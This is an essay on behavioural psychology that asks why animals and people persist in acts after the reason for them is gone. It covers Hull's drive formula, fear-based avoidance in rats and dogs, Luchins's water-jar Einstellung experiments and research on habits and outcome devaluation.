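The American psychologist Clark Hull wanted to explain anticipation without assuming a mind that looks ahead. Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, tried to deduce purposive behaviour from a few principles about stimuli and responses, much as theorems follow from axioms in geometry. His student Kenneth Spence later extended the part that deals with rewards. As Brown describes it, the mechanism works like this:

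1. A hungry rat runs through a maze and eats at the end. Eating is the goal response.
2. Eating becomes attached to whatever stimuli are present at the time, such as the look of the food box and the rat's own hunger pangs.
3. Some of these stimuli, including the hunger pangs, are also present earlier in the maze, so they start to trigger the goal response there.
4. The rat can't bite or chew food it hasn't reached, but it can sniff, salivate and lick its lips. Hull called this advance portion of eating the fractional anticipatory goal response.
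5. These small movements produce sensations, which can become a cue for the next turn. Spence added that the anticipatory response also increases the rat's motivation to run.

*Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, applies the idea to a rat that has learned to turn right in a T-shaped maze. Hull's mechanism explains the turn as a chain of stimuli and responses, replacing the natural explanation that the rat expects food on the right.

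Hull also had a formula for how strongly an animal tends to perform an act. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, gave this version in 1949:

*E* = *D* × *V* × *K* × *J* × *H*

| Symbol | Meaning | What it depends on when a rat works for food |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | reaction potential, the strength of the tendency to act | the five quantities below |
| *D* | drive | hours without food, with a peak at about 59 hours |
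| *V* | effect of the signal's intensity | how strong the stimulus is that prompts the act |
| *K* | incentive | the weight of the food |
| *J* | effect of delay | how soon the food follows the act |
| *H* | habit strength | the number of rewarded trials, rising towards a maximum of 1 |

Hull's *V* is unrelated to the value of a goal, which the rule for stopping also labelled *V*. Whether the animal acts also depends on inhibition and a threshold. Inhibition builds up as the animal repeats a response without reward, and partly fades with rest. The animal acts only if *E* minus inhibition exceeds the threshold.

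Hull multiplied habit strength (*H*), drive (*D*) and incentive (*K*), so an animal with no drive should do nothing, however well it knows the act and however large the reward. Spence instead added incentive to drive. UTEP's *Kenneth Spence* gives his formula as *H* × (*D* + *K*) minus inhibition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is 0.8, *D* is 5 and *K* is 3, and that the other terms can be ignored. A meal that reduces *D* to zero lowers Hull's product from 12 to zero, but lowers Spence's result only from 6.4 to 2.4. If a rat runs whenever the result exceeds 2, Spence's formula predicts that it will still run after the meal. On this account, the rat runs because the maze still makes it anticipate food, although it isn't hungry and running has not become a motive of its own.

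One experiment that Brown reports seems to favour Hull. Koch and Daniel taught 32 rats to press a bar for food after 22 hours without any, then fed them until they were full. The typical rat then pressed once before going five minutes without a response. But Brown suggests that rats this full may have wanted to rest, and a meal also removes the internal sensations to which pressing had become attached. In the later experiments on incentive learning, by contrast, fed rats sometimes pressed as much as hungry ones.

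Birch, Burnstein and Clark provided better evidence for anticipation. For 35 days, they fed rats only between 5.30 and 7.30 each evening. They then withheld food for 46 hours and counted how often the rats pushed down the empty food trough. The rats rarely did so for the first 19 hours. Pushing increased rapidly between 19 and 24 hours, around the usual mealtime, and had stopped by 32 hours, when the rats should have been even hungrier.

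This result has problems. The trough had always been in the cage, so the rats had had 35 days to learn that it was empty at other times, and pushing it without reward during the test may have discouraged them. In a second test, they ran to food faster after 22 or 25 hours without it than after 15 or 37. But they were faster at 25 hours than at 22, although nobody had ever fed them at 25. Anticipation of a regular mealtime affected how hard they worked, and hunger probably did too.

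### What survived of Hull's theory

Psychologists have since given up much of this system. Hull thought that hunger, thirst and pain all contributed to a single general drive that energised whatever the animal was disposed to do. Young and Brown name three critics, Edwin Guthrie, William Estes and Robert Bolles, who doubted that the concept of a general drive was needed. Guthrie gave the example of a full bladder, which is a persistent stimulus, and calling it a drive explains nothing more. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb defended a general energiser on different grounds. He argued that sensory signals reach the brain by a direct route that carries information and by a diffuse one that arouses the whole cortex.

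Hull's view that a reward works by reducing a drive has also lost support. James Olds found that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a bar repeatedly for a pulse of current, although the current satisfies no bodily need. Spence had already proposed, according to UTEP, that a habit forms when a stimulus and a response occur together, and that reward affects only incentive.

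The anticipatory lip-licking and salivating did not hold up as a literal explanation either. Researchers who recorded salivation while animals worked for food found that it did not reliably come before the act it was supposed to motivate. Most researchers now attribute the effect to an expectation, or to a motivational state in the brain, which may or may not be accompanied by licking or salivating. They study it by training a cue separately and then presenting it while the animal is doing something else. Overmier and Payne point out that the cue's effect depends on whether it signals food or pain, whether it announces the event or its absence, and what the animal is working for. Researchers still use the part of the theory that matters for persistence, which is that a cue for a reward can motivate an act in a way that hunger alone does not explain.

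### Learned fear

Acts that prevent something bad are harder to explain by their rewards. If a rat jumps in time to avoid a shock, it isn't obvious what rewards the jump. Mowrer's (1939) *A stimulus-response analysis of anxiety and its role as a reinforcing agent* offered an answer that dominated the field for decades. Pain arouses fear without any learning, and a signal that regularly precedes pain comes to arouse fear by itself. Fear is unpleasant, so any act that ends the signal, or takes the animal away from it, brings relief, and the relief strengthens the act. On this account the rat's immediate goal is to stop being afraid, and jumping can achieve that even when the shock has been turned off.

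Neal Miller tested this idea in 1948, in an experiment that Brown describes. Miller gave 25 rats shocks in a white compartment and let them escape through an open door into a black one. He then switched off the shock permanently and closed the door, which the rats could now open by turning a small wheel above it. If a rat didn't turn the wheel within 100 seconds, Miller removed it from the compartment. Thirteen of the rats learned to turn the wheel and did so faster and faster. The other 12 rarely turned it early on, and their fear wore off before they could learn.

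Miller then disconnected the wheel, so that only pressing a bar would open the door. The 13 rats gave up the wheel and learned to press the bar, again without any shock. If they had come to like turning the wheel for its own sake, they should have kept turning it even after it stopped opening the door. The rats did have a learned drive to get out of the white compartment, but turning the wheel was only a means of doing so.

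Brown and Jacobs thought the reward for Miller's rats might instead have been relief from frustration, because the rats were used to running into the black compartment and the closed door stopped them. In their own experiment, they gave rats 22 shocks that the rats could not shorten or prevent, each after a tone and a blinking light. Later, without shocks, the rats could end the tone and light by jumping a low hurdle, and they got faster at this over the first 20 trials. Rats that had never been shocked got slower, which suggests that the tone and light were not unpleasant enough by themselves to explain the jumping.

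Kalish varied the amount of fear more systematically. He paired a signal with shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times, then presented it alone 0, 3, 9 or 27 times before giving the rats a hurdle to jump. The rats learned to jump better the more often he had paired the signal with shock, and worse the more often he had presented it alone. Their history predicted how well they would learn an act they had not yet performed, which is the kind of independent evidence Brown asked for.

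Fear also energised behaviour unrelated to escape. Brown, Kalish and Farber measured how hard rats jumped when a toy pistol was fired. They paired a buzzer and light with shock over four days, and the rats jumped harder and harder when the pistol went off during these cues. The jumps grew steadily weaker over 12 further trials without shock, but were stronger again after a day's rest. Fear that has worn off in one session can therefore partly return by the next without any new shock.

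### Dogs that kept jumping

Miller's 12 unsuccessful rats lost their fear quite quickly. In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne found much more persistent behaviour in dogs. They put each dog in a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on ten seconds before an extremely strong shock, and the dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier in time. The dogs learned this after only a few shocks. After the experimenters switched off the shock, the dogs typically kept jumping for 200 more trials, often faster than before.

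On some trials the experimenters put up a sheet of glass, so that the dog had to stay where it was and could discover that no shock followed. This stopped only a minority of the dogs from jumping. Shocking the dogs for jumping also failed with most of them. Combining the two methods worked for most of the dogs.

A dog that always jumps in time gets no shock whether the shock is on or off, so it has no way of finding out that the shock has been turned off. An animal that presses a disconnected food lever, by contrast, sees that no food arrives. The dog could learn that the danger has gone only by staying put, and its success at avoiding the shock keeps it from doing so. Its continued jumping therefore does not by itself show that jumping has become a motive in its own right, though someone who knew only that the shock was off might well conclude that it had.

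Brown reports that Solomon and Wynne thought quick avoidance preserves fear in a similar way. On their account, fear wears off only if the signal arouses it fully and no shock follows, and a dog that leaves within a second or two is never exposed to the signal long enough to become fully afraid. They also suggested that very strong shocks might leave some fear that ordinary extinction could never completely remove.

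Because jumping takes little effort, even a small risk of shock can be enough to keep the dog jumping. Suppose that a shock is 100 times as bad for the dog as a jump. Under the rule for stopping, it should jump as long as it thinks that staying carries more than a 1% chance of shock. Suppose also that it was shocked all seven times it stayed, and that it estimates the risk by a standard formula, the number of shocks plus one, divided by the number of times it stayed plus two. It would then have to stay safely about 790 times before the estimate fell to 1%. A dog that suspected a sudden change in the rules would learn much faster, because it would give less weight to the old shocks. Still, a modest number of trials behind glass might not be enough, even for an animal that jumps only to avoid shock.

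### Avoidance without visible fear

Mowrer's account doesn't easily explain the behaviour of practised animals, which often don't look afraid. Solomon's dogs were frantic early in training, but many later jumped almost casually. If fear drives the jump and relief rewards it, a dog with hardly any fear should have little reason to jump and get little relief from it.

Estes and Skinner found that rats pressing a bar for food stop when they hear a tone that usually comes before a shock, so the interruption gives a rough measure of fear that is separate from avoidance. In 1963 Kamin, Brimer and Black applied this method to rats that had learned to avoid shock. The warning signal interrupted food-seeking less in rats that had avoided 27 shocks in a row than in rats that had avoided 9, so fear had declined while avoidance was becoming more reliable.

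A defender of Mowrer can reply that the animals act before the signal has time to frighten them. Fear would then work like a fridge-door alarm, which doesn't sound if people close the door promptly. Experimenters can test this by delaying the animal, which should bring the fear back. But if the reply is right, fear doesn't prompt each quick jump, so something else must, perhaps a habit triggered by the signal.

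A practised animal may also be acting less to escape danger than to reach a place where it can relax. Bagne (1974), in *The Role of Fear-Withdrawal and Relaxation-Approach in Avoidance Responding*, tried to separate these two motives. Withdrawal was relatively more important early in learning. The group that persisted longest without shock did so mainly because of relaxation and approach. Animals with still more practice gave up sooner, because they had begun to relax in the shock area as well. If Bagne was right, the act outlasted most of the fear but still took the animal to a place where it could relax.

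Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that a trained animal expects no shock if it responds and a shock if it doesn't, and prefers no shock. This explains how the animal can avoid the shock calmly, just as people lock their doors at night without feeling afraid. It also explains why the animal learns nothing from trials on which it responds, since no shock comes, as it expected. None of these explanations requires jumping to have become a motive in itself.

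### Rats that stopped running but kept pressing

*Persistence of a response in the apparent absence of motivation* (Journal of Experimental Psychology, 1961) reports a harder case. In the study, 80 rats kept pressing a lever to end warning signals after they had stopped running in response to the same signals. If running is a sign of fear, the rats were no longer afraid and had lost the obvious motive for pressing. However, the running later partly recovered.

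The argument depends on using one response to measure the motive for another, and Hull's formula shows how that can go wrong. In an example with invented numbers and the other terms left out, fear replaces hunger as the drive *D*, *H* is 0.6 for running and 0.8 for pressing, and the rat acts only if *D* × *H* is above 1.5.

| Situation | Running | Pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Fear is 5 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 |
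| Fear is still 5, but running has built up inhibition of 2 | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 4.0 |
| After a rest, half of that inhibition has faded | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Fear has fallen to 2.2, with no inhibition | 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32 | 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 |

In the second row, the rat has stopped running although it is as frightened as ever, because inhibition affects only the response that the rat has repeated in vain, not pressing. In the last row, fear has fallen by more than half, but enough remains to keep the rat pressing. Effort could have a similar effect. Hull held that the more work a response takes, the fewer unrewarded repetitions an animal makes before giving up, and running probably takes more work than pressing a lever.

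A single fear can also affect two responses differently. Brown describes frightened rats that drank much less than usual but defecated more. Their drinking dropped because they were afraid, so a response can fade while the fear remains. Running could fail in the same way if the signals made a rat freeze.

The running partly recovered, so extinction had not erased whatever made the signals prompt it. Fear may have stayed constant while inhibition faded, as in the third row of the table. Alternatively, fear may have disappeared for a while and then returned, as it seems to have done in the rats that jumped at the pistol after a day's rest. The timing of the lever presses matters because returned fear could explain presses made after a rest, but not those made immediately after the rats stopped running. Those immediate presses would have to depend on fear that had never gone, or on something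 else.

It would be circular to explain the rats' pressing by fear if the pressing is the only evidence that they were afraid. If fear was still present, a separate test should detect it, such as firing a toy pistol during the signals and seeing how much the rats jump. If they jump no more than rats that have never been shocked, and still press, fear becomes a poor explanation for the pressing.

Even then, the pressing might have a purpose. An experimenter could test this by disconnecting the lever so that pressing no longer ended the signals. If the rats soon stopped, they would have been pressing to end the signals, whether from fear, for relief or because the signals were annoying. If they carried on for a long time, habit would seem more likely. Neither result would show that they pressed for the sake of pressing. On the evidence of the running alone, the study's title is right to say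 only that motivation was *apparently* absent.

### Avoidance in people

People can learn to fear things that have never hurt them. Brown suggests that a child first connects words like "hot" and "hurt" with real pain, and that a parent can then make the child afraid of a new object just by pointing at it and saying the word. He knew a small child who called matches, cigarettes, bonfires and stoves "Ow!" before she could name them. Someone who learns a fear this way and always keeps away may never get direct evidence of whether the danger still exists.

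This matters for treating anxiety disorders. The research collection *Avoidance* (2016) describes how people with these disorders avoid things to an extreme degree. Therapists often ask patients to face what they fear without their usual precautions, assuming that the avoidance will stop once the fear is gone.

Bram Vervliet and Ellen Indekeu tested that assumption on volunteers in 2015. The volunteers first learned that a signal meant a shock was coming and that clicking a button would cancel it. Their fear declined, much as it had in the practised animals, as they discovered that the button worked. The experimenters then stopped the shocks and took the button away. At first the volunteers became more afraid, as we should expect if clicking had been keeping their fear low. After more signals without shocks, the fear wore off. But when the button came back, many started clicking again. In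 a second experiment, the button stayed in place and the experimenters told the volunteers not to click it, with the same result.

So a person can keep avoiding something after their fear of it has extinguished, as judged by measures other than the avoidance itself. This supports part of what the 1961 study seemed to show about rats. But it doesn't show that the volunteers had acquired a drive to click. A click takes almost no effort, so even a slight suspicion that the shocks might return would be reason enough. The volunteers also hadn't been clicking when they learned that the signal was safe, so the return of the button could easily suggest that the original rules applied again. The experimenters could remove this suspicion by taking the electrodes off and showing the volunteers that no shock was possible. Continued clicking after that would need a different explanation, and habit would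 be the first to check.

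## Why might an agent keep the old act when a better one exists?

Allport cites as evidence an experiment, published in 1933, in which H. C. Gilhousen trained rats to follow a long and difficult path to a goal, then offered them a short and easy one. According to Allport, the rats kept to the long path for a time, even after they had learned the easier one. He concluded that "old and useless habits have considerable power in their own right".

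The rats had the same need and the same reward as before, but now they had a better way of getting the reward. A new act replaces an old one if the agent knows about the new act, can perform it, expects it to work and finds it better by its own standard. The sailor may not have heard that the firm ashore is hiring, may expect it to fail before it pays him, or may dislike office work more than night watches. "Short" and "easy" are the experimenter's standards, and a rat might prefer a long dark tunnel to a short run under a bright lamp.

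The failure of Gilhousen's rats to switch is harder to explain than most because they had learned the better path, so they didn't keep to the old one out of ignorance.

### Options the agent has never tried

Chapuis, Durup and Thinus-Blanc let hamsters explore two areas separately, then let some of them explore a path connecting the areas. In the test, the hamsters could go from one area to the other by a longer, familiar path or by two shorter new ones. Those that had explored the connecting path showed a clearer preference for one of the shortcuts than the other hamsters did. Walking the long way seems to have taught them how the two areas were arranged, without making them stick to that route. An animal without this knowledge might keep to a long path only because it doesn't know where a new one leads.

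An agent can also know about an option but underrate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each trip on a rat's usual path is worth 6 to it. A new path would be worth 8, but the rat expects only 5 because the entrance is narrow. If the rat always takes the path it rates higher, it will never enter the new one. After 100 trips it will have missed out on 200 in total, and its estimate will still be 5 because nothing has corrected it.

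An agent that overrates an untried option doesn't stay wrong for long, because it tries the option. A rat that expected a reward of 9 from a path worth 4, for example, would take the path and find out. So when an agent is wrong about an untried option for a long time, it has usually underrated it. Similarly, Solomon's dogs didn't learn that the shock was off because they jumped before it was due.

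An experimenter can correct the rat's mistake by blocking the usual path for one trip. If the rat averages its old estimate of 5 with the 8 from that trip, it rates the new path at 6.5 and switches. But first trips often go badly. If the rat hesitates and bumps into things, the trip might be worth only 4. Its estimate would then fall to 4.5, and it would return to the usual path. One forced trip may be too few, and until the rat has had several, its persistence shows only that it expects less from the new path than from the old one.

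### When changing costs more than it saves

Sometimes an agent knows that another act is better and still has good reason not to change. If a new route saves 5 seconds a trip but takes 60 seconds to learn, an agent that will make fewer than 12 more trips loses time by switching.

| Trips still to make | Time saved on the trips | Net gain from changing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 seconds | −30 seconds |
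| 12 | 60 seconds | 0 |
| 13 | 65 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 40 | 200 seconds | 140 seconds |

It takes 12 trips on the new route to recover the time spent learning it. Someone who will make the journey only six more times should therefore stay on the old route, although an observer with a map might think them stubborn. If there is only an even chance that the new route saves any time, the expected saving falls to 2.5 seconds a trip, and recovering the learning time takes 24 trips.

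An agent has to learn a faster route only once, but it may have to spend time choosing between routes on every trip. If stopping at the fork to choose takes 6 seconds and the faster route saves 5, the agent does better to take the old route without stopping, however many trips remain.

When people plan, they seem to avoid both complicated representations of a task and switching from one representation to another. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* describes two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which participants could choose among simplified representations of a task. The researchers' model of someone with both tendencies accounted for the participants' good choices, bad choices and reaction times.

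### Luchins's water jars

In 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments on sticking with an inefficient method. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes one of his problems. Volunteers had to measure out 100 units of water using jars A, B and C, which held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves B − A − 2C.

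After several problems that needed this method, Luchins gave his volunteers some that also had a shorter solution. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness training that used the same task, includes one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method gives 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 also gives 20.

Luchins's trained volunteers used the long method about four-fifths of the time. Virtually everyone in a control group without the practice used the short one, according to the encyclopedia article *Einstellung effect*. About 64% of the trained volunteers failed a problem that only the short method could solve, compared with 5% of the controls. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* notes that many of those who failed said the problem was insoluble. People who say this want the answer and can't see how to get it, so their failure doesn't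 show a fondness for the long method.

The effect of a warning also suggests that trained volunteers had overlooked the short method. When Luchins told them "Don't be blind", more than half found it, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The warning didn't change the short method, so it probably worked by making people look for it. People may also have taken it as a hint that the experimenter wanted a different answer, which would give them a new reason to change. A large minority still used the long method. Psychology Software Tools reproduces an introduction to some later experiments that describes most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect as quite ineffective.

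Studies of eye movements help explain why telling people to look for a better method doesn't always work. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* reports that when expert chess players think of a solution, it draws their attention towards information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even when they believe they are looking for alternatives. Similarly, *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* cites evidence that people who never find the short method in water-jar problems keep attending to the parts of the old solution. These people have every opportunity to see the better act, so an observer could easily assume that they have seen it.

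### Does more practice make people less flexible?

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this on 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems. Each student then did two problems that could be solved by either the practised method or a shorter one, one problem that only the shorter method could solve, and two more that allowed either. The table shows the percentage of students who succeeded at each stage.

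| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the short-method-only problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The trained groups had only about a dozen students each, so the smaller differences mean little, but the overall trend is strong and contradicts Luchins. The students were also more flexible than his volunteers, since all the students solved the problem that needed the short method after five practice problems, while most of his volunteers failed it after about as much practice.

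This result is awkward for Allport. He had conceded to McDougall that a skill loses its driving power once it becomes automatic. If the students had kept to the long method because it had become a motive, we would expect them to give it up more readily as they mastered it. Instead they held on to it more, while becoming faster. The last practice problem took students an average of 41 seconds in the group that did five, and 18 seconds in the group that did 40. (Allport could reply that 40 problems are too few to perfect anything. Some theories do predict that flexibility recovers once a method becomes automatic, but Crooks and McNeil saw no sign of this.)

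The last row has the closest human parallel to Gilhousen's rats. Everyone who did ten practice problems went on to solve the problem that needed the short method, so they had all just used it, but 40% of them did not use it on both of the next two problems. They knew the method, but each problem has new numbers, so they still had to notice that it would work again, a difficulty that a rat at a familiar fork doesn't have.

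Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, offer an explanation that makes the volunteers look more sensible. They reanalysed Luchins's data, including his experiments with warnings, time pressure and different numbers of problems, and found that a single model could explain all the effects. In the model, people start with preferences from earlier problems and have limited time to revise them.

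A simple calculation shows how practice could affect even a sensible person. Suppose that looking for a shortcut takes 2 seconds and finding one saves 10, so looking is worthwhile if the chance of a shortcut is above 20%. Suppose also that, after n practice problems without a shortcut, people estimate this chance as 1/(n + 2), the formula used earlier for the dogs. The estimate is 33% after one problem, 14% after five and about 2% after 40. Someone who reasons this way soon stops looking and so misses shortcuts when they appear.

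If effort affects which method people use, making the long method more laborious should make them more likely to switch to a shorter one. In *Einstellung defused*, some participants worked with real jars at a sink, where every extra step meant more pouring. They were less likely to persist with the long method than participants without jars. This fits the effort explanation, but handling the jars may also have made the short solution easier to see.

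### Rats that knew the shorter path

Gilhousen's rats had already learned the easy path, so the effort of learning it can't explain why they kept taking the long one. They may still have underrated the easy path if their first few trips along it were slow and hesitant. Apart from that, the most likely explanations are that they had practised the long path more, that cues along the way triggered the old turns, or that choosing between the paths took effort.

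*The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (Hull, 1934) explains in detail how practice could have this effect. Hull was trying to explain an experiment by Valentine. Rats had to walk past a closed door to the end of an alley, and on their way back the door was open and led to food. Valentine later left the door open all the time. Many of the rats still walked to the end of the alley first, although this route was nearly four times as long from the door as the direct one. Eventually they all took the short way. The rats had learned that the door was shut on the way out, so some of their persistence may have come from not knowing that this had changed.

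Hull thought that long training had strengthened the tendency to walk on, while the closed door had inhibited the tendency to turn in. Small disturbances, such as a noise or a flea bite, would occasionally lift the inhibition and send a rat through the door. Because rewards work better when they come sooner, each short trip would strengthen the tendency to turn in by 0.428 units, while each long trip would strengthen the tendency to walk on by only 0.096. Two short trips would add more (0.856) than eight long ones (0.768), so the rat would come to prefer the short path even if it rarely took it at first. A rat that never reacted to disturbances might never change. On this account, an animal can keep making a useless detour indefinitely without any motive for it.

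Hull also predicted that a buzzer just before the choice would make a well-trained rat likely to take the direct path, and that the rat would tend to go back to the detour once the noise stopped. This would be a good test because the buzzer gives the rat no information about either path. If the buzzer changes the rat's choice, then the rat probably had not been choosing the detour on the basis of rating it higher.

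A familiar cue, such as a fork in a maze, could trigger a rat's usual turn even if the rat knows that a shorter path leads to the food. *Place versus response learning revisited* describes rats trained on a maze that experimenters then rearranged to test place and response learning separately. Well-trained rats had learned both strongly. In an older experiment, Carr and Watson trained rats to run down a straight alley and then shortened it by half. The rats ran past the food and into the new end wall.

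Allport's report that the rats persisted only "for a time" fits these explanations well. As a rat uses the short path more, that path becomes as well practised as the old one, and choosing it should take less effort. A weak motive could also fade, so the timing doesn't rule one out, but it gives no particular reason to believe in one.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

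| Possible reason for keeping to the long path | What the experimenter changes | What the rat should do if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| It underrates the short path | Blocks the long path for a few trips, then reopens it | Stay on the short path |
| It has practised the long path more | Gives new rats equal training on both paths before they can choose | Take the short path from the first free choice |
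| Cues at the fork set off the old turn | Changes the walls and floor, or starts the rat from another side | Stop favouring the long path |
| Choosing costs more than it saves | Makes the long path much longer | Switch once it has felt the difference |

Blocking the long path also gives the rat practice on the short one, so the number of forced trips matters. Two or three good trips could correct a mistaken estimate, but they could hardly match the practice from hundreds of earlier runs. If rats trained equally on both paths still chose the long one, in changed surroundings and even as it took longer and longer, they would be getting something from it that the short path didn't offer. That could be the running itself or something as ordinary as a darker tunnel.

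## How can an act outlast the removal of its reward?

Gilhousen's rats took a longer path than they needed to, but they still found food at the end. Animals and people often keep performing an act even after the reward stops coming or they stop wanting it.

### When the reward stops coming

An animal can discover that a lever no longer delivers a reward only by pressing it and getting nothing. If presses often went unrewarded before, a few more unrewarded presses are weak evidence that anything has changed. This is one explanation of the partial reinforcement extinction effect, the well-established finding that an act rewarded only some of the time usually takes longer to extinguish than one rewarded every time.

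Suppose one rat has received food for every press of a lever, and another for one press in five, at random. The experimenter disconnects both levers, and each rat presses ten times without getting anything. For the first rat, even one failure is enough to show that something has changed. For the second rat, a working lever would produce ten failures in a row with a probability of 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. If the rat earned 100 pellets in training, it probably had about 11 runs of failures at least this long.

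Real levers sometimes jam, so suppose the first rat's lever fails on 5% of presses even when it is connected, and that both rats start out thinking there is a 1% chance their lever is disconnected. The table shows how that estimate should rise.

| Failures in a row | Lever used to work on 95% of presses | Lever used to work on 20% of presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 2% |
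| 10 | almost 100% | 9% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 47% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 89% |

If the food is worth 10 to the rats and the effort of a press is equivalent to losing 0.5, pressing is worthwhile as long as the chance of food is above 5%. On these numbers, the first rat should give up after 3 failures and the second after 26. The second would persist almost nine times as long, even though both press only for food.

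This explanation doesn't fully fit how real animals behave. Some experimenters have given animals partial reward, then a run of trials with a reward every time, then no reward at all. The change should be as obvious to these animals as to those that were always rewarded, yet they still tend to persist for longer. The American psychologist Abram Amsel proposed that animals on partial reward learn to keep responding while frustrated, because the next response may be rewarded, and that they do the same once rewards stop. On either explanation, the animal persists because of how it was rewarded before.

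In 1942, the American psychologist David McClelland proposed treating functional autonomy as an extinction phenomenon. If he was right, an interest that seems to have become independent may just be taking a long time to die out. Many rewards that matter to people, such as praise, fish or a profitable deal, come irregularly, so we should expect the acts that earn them to fade slowly. On this view, the act will weaken if it continues to bring nothing, whereas a motive in its own right could last indefinitely. We can't tell the two apart by watching briefly, and even the month that Olson watched his rats may not have been long enough.

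The reading doesn't fit every case. The banker has not been on any unpaid voyages, so his longing could not have extinguished in this way, and something else must explain why it persists.

### When the animal no longer wants the reward

Outcome devaluation removes the goal without changing what the act produces. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an early experiment of this kind by Christopher Adams. It had three stages:

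1. Rats learned to press a lever for food.
2. Adams gave them the food together with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, so that they came to dislike it.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which now produced nothing.

In experiments with this design, a control group usually gets the same food and drug on separate days. These rats have felt just as ill but have no reason to connect the illness with the food.

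Experimenters disconnect the lever here, as in the tests on fed rats, so that the rat can rely only on what it already knows. To press less than the control rats, it has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

The drawback is that the rats are also undergoing extinction, so all of them will press less as the test goes on. Experimenters therefore keep the test short and measure how much further each devalued response falls than one whose reward is still attractive.

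Adams's moderately trained rats pressed less once they disliked the food, but rats trained long after they had learned the task kept pressing. Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that an animal in this state keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if offered it. Psychologists call such a response a habit because the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

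### Why a habit is not a drive

A habit is probably the clearest case of an act that outlasts its goal, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the overtrained rat gets anything out of pressing. If pressing had become its own motive, the rule for stopping would include an added value *u* for each press. A habit doesn't need a *u*, because the rat presses when it sees the lever, without weighing up what pressing is worth.

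Hunger makes a rat restless when there is no food about, and fear led Miller's rats to learn a new way out of the white compartment. A habit does neither. It depends on its cue, and Bouton reports that a rat's habitual pressing weakens in a different box. Someone who loves sailing would look for a boat in an unfamiliar port, but someone who only had a habit of boarding a particular ship would have no reason to.

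Goals can still determine whether a person encounters the cue for a habit. In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) imagine a man called Tom who always drinks a beer when he gets home from work, even when he isn't thirsty and doesn't want to get drunk. He wouldn't do it at another time or place. Opening the can may be a habit, while the evening as a whole still serves his wish to relax. If he took a second job in the evenings, he might stop drinking the beer without anyone trying to change the habit.

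Habits can also turn back into goal-directed acts. Bouton found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual response depend on its outcome again. He concludes that habit learning suppresses the rat's knowledge of what the lever produces but does not erase it.

### How much training does a habit take?

Repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a habit to form, though it is the usual explanation. According to Smith and Graybiel, animals can form habits without extended training on an interval schedule, where food becomes available after a varying length of time and the next press collects it. If food becomes available every 30 seconds on average, a rat gets about two pellets a minute whether it presses 20 times a minute or 40. If one press in ten produced food instead, doubling the rate of pressing would double the food. One theory is that habits form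 when working harder makes little difference to how much reward the animal gets.

Even after long training, an act often stays goal-directed. Eder and Dignath describe a classic experiment in which rats learned two acts, each earning a different food. The experimenters trained the rats extensively, then paired one of the foods with a toxin, and the rats cut back on the act that had earned it. They often didn't stop completely, which some researchers took as a sign of habit. But the rats may have been checking whether the act still produced nothing, or may not have fully come to dislike the food.

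Eric Thrailkill, Bouton and their colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food only while a 30-second tone was on. Even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 food rewards, the rats pressed less once they disliked the food. Rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after only about 360 rewards.

The researchers suspected that whether rats formed a habit depended on how predictable the food was. They compared rats that earned food in about half of the tones with rats that earned it in every tone, keeping the total number of rewards the same. Only the rats that earned food every time formed a habit. A second pair of experiments with 6-second tones gave the same result. Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward becomes predictable. However, when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether the food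 was predictable or not.

With the tones, irregular reward made pressing less habitual, although it usually slows extinction. A rat that earns food unpredictably tends to keep pressing for longer when the food stops, but gives up sooner when the food becomes disgusting. Persistence after one change is therefore weak evidence of persistence after the other. For example, someone who saw only that a gambler kept playing through a long losing streak could not conclude that he would keep playing if he stopped caring about money.

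### Three days of button pressing

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) describes the first experiment to show that extra training could produce a habit in people. After fasting for at least six hours, 32 volunteers pressed buttons in a brain scanner to earn chocolates and corn chips. Each food had its own button and abstract picture, which stayed on the screen while the volunteers could earn that food. Rewards followed an interval schedule, becoming available every ten seconds on average.

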